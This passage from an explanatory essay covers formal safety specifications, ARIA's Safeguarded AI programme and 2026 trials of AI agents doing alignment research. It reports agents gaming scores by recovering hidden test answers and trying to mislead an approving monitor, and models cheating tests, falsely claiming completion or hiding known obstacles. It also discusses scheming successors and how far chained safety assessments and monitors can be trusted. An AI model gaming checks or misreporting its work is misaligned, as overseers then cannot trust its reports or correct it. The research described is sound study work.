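Now suppose the requirement is that a chatbot's advice must not cause serious harm. An AI system can again produce cases in which two candidate specifications give different verdicts, but people often won't be able to tell which is right. If the chatbot tells someone to halve the dose of a medicine, the effect depends on the person's illness, their other medicines and what they do next. The specification therefore needs a very detailed world model to define "harm" exactly. In borderline cases, people who know all the facts still disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Unlike the sorting program, the chatbot also has no single correct output for each input, so nobody can tell when the list of clauses is complete.

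*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the British programme, sketches a specification for an AI controller. The specification caps the probability that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Without that comparison, the controller might count as responsible for every accident that happened while it was running.

But comparing the controller with doing nothing creates another gap. If the controller has replaced the people who ran a power grid, doing nothing could mean a total blackout. A careless controller might cause a smaller blackout and still meet the specification, provided it hurt only people whom the total blackout would also have hurt. Comparing the controller with a competent human operator instead would require defining a competent operator.

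People can also replace harm with something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions. But Goodhart's law applies here too, and a capable system could reduce admissions by persuading sick people to stay home. The problem gets worse as the system gets better at planning.

Another idea is to forbid only advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful. That avoids modelling the whole world, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its internal activity. Interpretability researchers cannot yet provide one, so a team that leaves both specification and interpretability to future AI researchers could find that solving each problem depends on first solving the other.

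Developers could also let a system learn the specification from people's choices, but most kinds of data do not show what people want, however much of it there is. Someone who always takes the train instead of flying may be afraid of flying, short of money or worried about the climate, and more train journeys would not reveal which, though these explanations predict different choices when fares change. The learned specification is also usually a neural network, which people would find hard to audit.

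Specifications can still be useful for narrower purposes. For example, a specification can define a car's safety exactly in terms of collisions, even if there is no exact definition of recognising a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues also list targets that need no general definition of harm, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. People can already state these requirements, so these projects mainly lack specialised labour, which AI is beginning to supply.

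### ARIA's bet on AI progress

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published his plan in February 2024. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI-based system that would let another AI act only within proven limits. One AI component would help people write a world model and a specification, another would search for proofs, and a training process would produce controllers that were easy to verify.

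The plan had three technical areas, and each was meant to refute a common objection:

| Original area | Objection it was meant to refute | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | ARIA renamed it "Tooling", widened it and gave it more money |
| Machine learning | A provably safe system could not compete economically | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 |
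| Applications | Nobody would use provably safe systems | ARIA moved its focus from physical systems to cybersecurity |

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit for the machine-learning work. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, but cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous twelve months, every leading model had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same thing. He came to think ARIA was more likely than not to reject every applicant. A dedicated team also seemed much less valuable once he expected general models to acquire many of the abilities it would develop "soon by default". When a colleague asked why they didn't stop, he quickly agreed that they should.

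ARIA stopped funding a piece of research because it expected other people's AI systems to do it, and moved the money to work those systems would need. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, confirms that the £18 million went to tooling.

ARIA also tried to make its forecast more likely to come true. It plans to release its tools openly, and Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their next models on tasks such as verifying a firewall. He argued that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a program has to be right in every case, not only those tested. This holds if the specification is right. If the specification requires only an ordered list, a model in training would get full marks for returning an empty list every time.

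By May 2026, the plan had become much broader. Ammann describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to model systems and prove things about them. Most existing proof software is designed for human users, so the programme aims to store models, specifications and proofs in a form that agents can search, divide up and work on in parallel. The toolkit is meant to cover software, hardware, physical systems that contain neural networks, and scientific models. ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first use because AI is making attacks easier and HACMS had already shown that verified software can resist them. Its 2026 funding call asked teams to find the most ambitious security-critical systems that anyone could verify at the time, and included a separate track for teams that would attack the results.

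### Which part of the bet paid off?

ARIA's forecast about proofs was fairly accurate. Less than a year after the decision, OpenAI's models were proving new theorems and writing many of the proofs in Lean. A specialist team that started in late 2025 would have struggled to keep up.

But the cancelled area covered more than proofs. The team was also supposed to turn experts' knowledge and messy data, such as spreadsheets and sensor readings, into formal models, and to train controllers that performed well and had a provably safe backup to take over when verification failed. New theorems are little evidence that AI can do either. Translating a mathematician's argument into Lean is a related skill, but that argument is already nearly exact, unlike an engineer's knowledge of a power grid. Africa reports one view that theoretical computer science will be slow to automate for a similar reason,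 as it is hard to check whether somebody has turned a real problem into the right abstract one.

Faster AI progress made proofs easier to produce, but it also undermined part of the original plan by leaving less time to build institutions that would require proofs. Dalrymple had hoped to persuade rival countries and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. He thought they might agree if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. By 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely, and ARIA had given up its assumption that companies might keep dangerous general models from the public. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids.

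People still have to decide what the proofs should be about. Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit. The programme therefore funds tools that help people state what they want, including things they know but have never put into words, and that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds ways for the people affected by a system to decide together how much risk to accept. A regulator who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system a company has actually installed.

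This suggests deferring only part of the problem. A team that would otherwise spend years writing proofs by hand can reasonably wait for AI, or use the AI that already exists. The case for relying on AI is much weaker for a team trying to define harm, because that team lacks a concept as well as labour. ARIA's approach assumes that agents can help a great deal without being trusted blindly, but Ammann says that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, which applies to both teams. Specifications written with an agent's help are harder to check than proofs, because a small program can check a proof but can't tell whether a specification matches what people meant.

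### Can anyone model the real world well enough?

Critics of formal guarantees argue that the world is too complex and chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. A proof about an inaccurate model may be worthless, even if a computer has checked it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a specification proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a minute and ε is one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability is 99% for 1,000 steps, or about 17 hours, but only about 0.5% for a year. The real system may do much better than that, since an error in the model need not lead to harm, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

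They therefore propose approving a system for a limited time and renewing the approval only if the system passes verification again. Meanwhile, a monitor would look for signs that the model was wrong. This helps with errors that show up before they do damage.

Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably. If such a system can predict the world well enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be so, but the AI's predictions could come from a network that nobody can read, while a guarantee needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability, especially for models of human behaviour. An accurate model of people would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and it would probably not be readable.

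For people, they suggest a model that lists what somebody might do without predicting which of those things they will do. The verifier must show that the system is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but the safety requirement can be too strict. If the model lets any pedestrian step into the road at any moment, a car can be proved safe only if it crawls past every pavement. If engineers rule out sudden steps, the proof does not cover a pedestrian who steps out suddenly.

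Researchers could try to avoid world models by extracting a readable set of rules from the AI system and proving that the rules are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could work in some settings but suspect it will often be harder than using a world model. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a description of how to play chess well. They leave the question of which approach is easier in each field to experiment.

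Their last reply is that the objection applies to every safety method. Anyone who relies on tests also makes assumptions about the world, for instance that people will use the system much as the testers did. In a world model, the assumptions are at least written down, so a regulator can challenge them. This is a good defence of formal methods against testing, but the guarantee is still only as good as the assumptions. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in hardware that the proofs assumed would work correctly.

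The most ambitious answer is to base the model on the laws of physics and verify every component from the sensors and chips upwards. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation. This approach would also take an immense amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want any system with a guarantee to have a backup in case the world doesn't behave as the model predicts. For example, switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so the car needs a simpler controller that can bring it safely to a stop.

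## What have AI systems achieved so far as alignment researchers?

ARIA gave up a line of research because it expected AI systems to catch up with it. By late 2026, several groups had tried using AI systems for AI research, including alignment research, and compared the results with human work.

Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's research code, and Transformer also mentions "auditing" agents that look for misbehaviour in new models. People chose the problem and usually the method in that work. In the 2026 trials, people still chose the problem, but the agents looked for the method.

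### A weak teacher and a strong student

OpenAI's Superalignment team used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model (the teacher) labels training examples, some of them incorrectly, and the strong model (the student) learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do as well as if every label had been correct.

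In spring 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The measure was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

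Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If a student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 75%, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours, and the computing and model use cost about $18,000. With the invented numbers, the researchers would have raised the student to 64.6%, and the agents would have raised it to 79.4%.

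The agents had advantages besides speed. They started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. After hundreds of submissions, a method may look good partly because it suits those particular test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the search.

Some of the agents' ideas surprised the human researchers. One method, which scored 0.75, trained the student on only half of the examples. It chose mainly those where the teacher's label fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples internally. The idea is that a wrong label will probably differ from the labels of similar examples.

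The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Giving them specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance worked much worse, because many of those ideas sounded reasonable but failed.

### Did the discoveries carry over?

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and computer code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

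They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that the guesses they got from the model before training were not good enough, and they had tried only one simple way of getting them. That may be right, but so far the method has worked only on small models.

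The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a question was often the correct one, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The chat task was the hardest to cheat on, so the researchers used it for the main search.

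### Ten failures that people can already measure

The next study covered ten problems instead of one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would make a model misbehave less. The study came out on 28 August as Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers can already describe and test for.

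Each failure had three to five public benchmarks for the agents to improve on, and one more that they never saw:

| Failure | What the model does | What the unseen benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | New questions, with the user pushing back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | Another family of tricks |
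| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in data it is processing | The model works as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Different text-based games |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
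| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Questions from a new field, science |

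The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each read the survey and the scores so far, and chose a method to try.
3. The agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules. For instance, agents could not train on benchmark data or copy the answers of a stronger model.
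4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could see it and reuse the code.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from different benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when scores are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

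The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, while their best for sycophancy closed only 26%.

### How far the fixes generalised

The top method beat the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held.

They then used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The selected methods did better than no training on almost every failure. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only about a quarter of the way to 1, although most of the problem had seemed to be gone judging by the benchmark score. A deception method from the middle of the agents' rankings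 did as well in the audit as the winner, so much of the agents' later progress on deception seems to have improved the benchmark scores without making the model noticeably more honest.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents working on prompt injection could see only one benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on it. Their method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

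The fixes may also have made the models less useful. A method failed if it clearly reduced general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions, but the tests were small, and only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If these changes were only noise and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. Anthropic's web page for the study says the fixes were made "without degrading capabilities", a stronger claim than these numbers support. The paper says its check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability was unchanged.

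### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents found a better method for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

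The people and the agents did not compete on equal terms. The people submitted written proposals for the researchers to carry out, and never saw a score or had a chance to revise. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the ability check, which may well be because of details that a person would have corrected after one trial run. Chen and colleagues accept that their volunteers may not be the strongest researchers in the field. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison but as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

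The humans' and agents' ideas differed less than their scores did. For deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method shared a core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it answers without pressure. The agents added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting everything it reads.

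The clearer advantage is cost. An agent used about $4 of model time an hour, not counting graphics processors, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Human ideas did not help the agents. The agents began with one person's proposal in 30 runs and chose their own starting point in 30 more, and both sets ended with similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

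This seems to conflict with the spring experiment, where different starting directions helped a lot. But the spring directions were vague, while the human proposals were detailed. The August agents had also read a literature survey before they began, which may already have covered most of what the human ideas offered. Chen and colleagues say that their test compares ways of choosing a direction and does not show whether human ideas help in general.

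### Cheating

Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these.

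Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The researchers excluded all 39. The count includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to hide. The next section covers whether people could rely on such checks with a more determined agent.

### Training a slightly stronger model

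In most of these tests, the researcher was much more capable than the model it was fixing. If people use each generation of AI to align the next, the researcher will be the weaker of the two. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this situation. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on a broad index of AI ability, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives.

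Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures together. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Published training recipes for other companies' models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

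This is an impressive result for so little data. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, whereas Anthropic's full training also has to cover behaviour outside the ten failures. Nobody has yet tested whether the improvement would last through long training on other tasks, which commercial models undergo. The gap of two index points is also tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

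In two longer runs, Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once. Twelve spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week on one with 72 billion. The best accepted scores were about 22% and 39%, respectively. Fixing one harm rarely made another noticeably worse, but making the model safer sometimes made it less useful. On the smaller model, one attempt scored 48%, more than twice the best accepted score, but the researchers' checks rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections on that model, 69 were at least partly for this reason.

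### The same model on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it no score to improve. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, written partly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about how "personas", the characters a language model can take on, are structured and how people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data expected by a model that makes predictions from tables.

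Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and the open web, and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. An author of each original paper reviewed the result. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results, although nearly all the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas.

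The agents went wrong after their first disappointing results. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods, but it tried only one, liked the early results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and dismissed all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but rather than start again, it wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

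The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents repeatedly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In a rerun of the second question, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

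Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question their own way. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them to write up a failure. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they disclose this. Still, the verdicts were clear, and they concern the same model that beat 28 researchers' proposals that summer. In the August study, Opus 4.8 could try a method, see its score and try again about 150 times. In this study, it had to decide for itself whether a result was good and when to give up on an approach.

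Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer can make it misbehave much more widely. The persona agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, and this was the one result that interested the reviewer.

### A larger trial, and what its judges could see

The biggest trial so far ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Nearly a thousand agents from 35 human-run laboratories produced 936 studies, many on the later stages of language-model training or on mechanistic interpretability. People set the broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and designed the experiments.

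Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian report on the trial, gives the scores out of ten. The agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00) and on whether the evidence supported their claims (9.32 to 7.23), but lower on novelty (7.05 to 7.45) and significance (7.04 to 7.34).

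A more concrete count shows a much larger difference than these seemingly small gaps in novelty and significance. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Left to themselves, the agents tended to choose small public models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

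The high marks for rigour warrant some caution. The trial also found that when reviewers read only the text of a paper, agents often overstated what a negative result showed and missed errors in the code. Near the end of the trial, one laboratory started a journal whose AI editors and reviewers ran the code as well as reading the papers. They caught flaws that text-only reviews had missed. If the judges who gave 9.02 mostly read text, they would have missed such flaws.

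Older tests of research ideas gave similar results. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared, and reviewers preferred the projects based on human ideas.

### Which of these problems had stalled?

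Of the problems covered here, training a strong model under a weak supervisor comes closest to a stalled problem on which agents made progress. In these tests, the methods people had developed since 2023 recovered about a fifth of the performance gap, and the agents recovered nearly all of it. But the researchers could calculate that gap only because they knew the correct answers. When people supervise a system more capable than they are, they may have no correct answers to show which of the agents' many methods worked. Wen and colleagues hope that a sufficiently general method, found on problems with known answers, will also work on problems without them. The test on Anthropic's production system has not yet shown any sign of this.

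Companies already knew ways to reduce the ten failures in the August study, and researchers mostly lacked the time to try more, so these problems hadn't stalled in the same sense. Chen and colleagues chose them because benchmarks existed, and contrast them with problems such as supervising work that people cannot judge, or getting a model to report everything it knows. They also expect agents to have nothing to work on when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and an agent that can try hundreds of half-hour experiments could try only a few of that length.

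Newer work has also kept to problems where results can be tested. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that runs its own experiments to develop safety training for a particular model, accepting a change only if it passes a fixed test. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) scores interpretability agents on finding features inside a model and compares their choices with those of experts.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing the measures. Agents do not seem ready to take over that design work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied people and agents creating benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal, above all in coming up with the ideas. METR likewise found that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful. No agent in these trials produced a definition of a concept like harm that experts adopted.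 The persona question came closest to that kind of work, and there the agent's reviewer, David Africa, wrote that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded earlier ones.

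## Can people rely on alignment research done by AI?

The agents in the 2026 trials did best when a program could score their results, but most stalled problems can't be scored this way. If AI systems produced a definition of harm or a theory of when models deceive, people would have to decide whether to accept it, and their decision would depend partly on how much they trusted those systems.

Leaving alignment research to AI systems looks circular. People want to do this because nobody has a dependable way to make AI systems trustworthy, but they can rely on the research only if the systems doing it are already trustworthy.

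### A chain of slightly stronger systems

The standard reply is that people can start with a system weak enough for them to check most of its work, so they don't have to begin by trusting a powerful one. They use the weak system to help align a slightly stronger one, which helps align its own successor, and so on. An alignment MVP would be one of these systems. Bowkis and colleagues label them Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. At each step, people and the current agent study the next one. If the evidence looks good enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps study the one after it.

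The chain removes the circularity as long as four things hold:

1. Agent 0 is not scheming.
2. Each step is small enough for the current agent to do the research that the next one requires.
3. People can tell at each step whether the next agent is safe, and hold it back if it isn't.
4. People can also judge the next agent's research well enough to use it when they assess the agent after that.

The evidence about current models is fairly encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. evhub would probably prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want, if it knew more and thought longer, to what a typical person would want. But the essay is mainly about why later models may be much harder to align. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that even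 current AIs seem pretty misaligned to him, and Bowkis and colleagues cite him on models that oversell incomplete work. Both judgements could be right, since a model can exaggerate what it has done without a hidden plan.

It is less certain that the steps will stay small. In the August trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a model only two points above it on an index of AI ability. According to Mowshowitz's weekly news digest *AI #193*, Anthropic has amended its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, to warn that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It would then have to take bigger steps or spend less time on each. Cotton-Barratt points out that a company could align several generations of models without really understanding why its methods worked, and each new generation would test whether the methods carried over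 or the company had been lucky.

Small risks also add up along a chain. If people have a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a misaligned successor at each of ten steps, they have about a 60% chance of making no mistakes. That chance rises to about 90% if each generation improves the methods enough to halve the risk of a mistake. The reply is therefore much stronger if AI systems make each assessment more reliable than the one before.

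There is a little evidence that AI models might want to do alignment research well. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let AI models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people from harm more diligently. But a model may not follow the rules it writes, and a model that had merely learned what people like to read would probably write the same ones.

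### What people have to judge at each step

Bowkis and colleagues use the term "overall safety assessment" for an estimate of the probability that a new agent isn't scheming. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. It has to be calibrated, so if people put the risk of scheming at 1% for each of a hundred different agents, about one of them should turn out to be a schemer.

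If people and agents find no way to align the next system, they will know they have failed and can decide not to deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing but wrong assessment, which could happen even if no agent sabotages anything.

One of the hard-to-supervise tasks in producing the assessment is deciding what a measurement means. Nobody can safely put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers use substitutes. They test whether the agent answers honestly, look for warning signs in its internal activity, and try their methods on small models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to use their judgement to decide how much the results reveal about an agent that runs a company's research.

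Another such task is combining the results. Two favourable studies provide less evidence than they seem to if both could be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues think an assessment can be disastrously wrong even when every study in it is correct within its stated uncertainty.

At first, people would make most of these judgements. Later, agents would invent the measures, propose research directions and write the assessments, while people would act more like a body that awards research grants. A flaw in a measure that an agent invented would affect every study that used it.

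Trial and error corrects such mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, people who approve a scheming agent may not discover their mistake until the agent has done something they can't undo. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time.

That seems too strict for the early agents in the chain, which are too weak to do irreparable harm, so people can learn from their misbehaviour. But the most important assessment is of the first agent that *could* do irreparable harm, and people will have tested their assessment methods only on weaker agents. Current models often write out their intentions as they reason, which makes misbehaviour easy to catch, but people can't count on stronger models to do the same.

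### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

People make mistakes in research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in research done by AI will be harder to find.

Their main reason is optimisation pressure. Training favours work that human judges approve of. If the judges can recognise an error, training tends to remove it, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the judges miss. More training may make these errors even harder to find.

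AI may also make unfamiliar kinds of errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. The test could also reveal its purpose in subtler ways, since models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from small clues.

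Agents that run on the same model have the same weights and training data, so they share many blind spots. A group of human researchers also has shared biases, but usually more varied ones.

The volume of AI research could also make it hard to check. An assessment might draw on far more studies than people could have produced, with connections between them that nobody has traced. Reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more mistakes.

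Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments use concepts that no person has.

Some of these problems already exist. The agents in the spring 2026 experiment converged on a few approaches unless researchers gave them different starting points, as one would expect of workers with the same blind spots. Arguments that humans can't understand are a problem for later. AI research also has an advantage that Bowkis and colleagues don't weigh against their five reasons, which is that agents can leave a complete record of their work. In the August trial, a monitor could read the records of every attempt, and few human laboratories could offer anything similar.

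### How often do models misreport their work?

Any count of errors includes only the ones that somebody caught. Bowkis and colleagues cite two rates that companies published after giving their models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task 29% of the time. These tasks elicit a model's worst behavior, because the only honest response is to report failure.

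Some newer models do much better on a different test. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and measured how often they pursued a high score instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests are too different from the earlier ones to show a trend, but the rates vary widely among current models. Companies that automate their alignment research could therefore face very different problems depending on which model they use.

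Even a 0.8% chance of cheating matters in a long project. An agent with 100 separate opportunities to cheat, and a 0.8% chance of taking each one, would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

A model can also do well on one kind of honesty and badly on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. That is a serious fault in a researcher, because a reviewer who doesn't know an experiment went wrong can't ask why.

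A low or falling rate of detected cheating can also be misleading, because the model may have become better at not getting caught. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, discussed this in lectures in November 2026. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) explains that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thinks developers can't yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

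### Ten studies that agree

A worked example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose people think a new agent is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and then ten studies all come out "safe". Each study gives that result 80% of the time if the agent is safe and 40% of the time if it is scheming, so each result doubles the odds that the agent is safe. If the studies are independent, the ten results multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

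Now suppose that all ten studies depend on a single theory of how a model acquires its character. There is a 20% chance that the theory is false, and if it is, every study will come out "safe" whatever the agent is like. The probability of ten "safe" results is then:

- for a safe agent, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.286
- for a scheming agent, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.200

The chance that the agent is scheming is 0.200 / (0.200 + 0.286), or about 41%. Ten favourable studies have brought it down only from 50%. Even a small doubt about the theory makes a large difference:

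| Chance that the shared theory is false | Chance of scheming after ten "safe" results |
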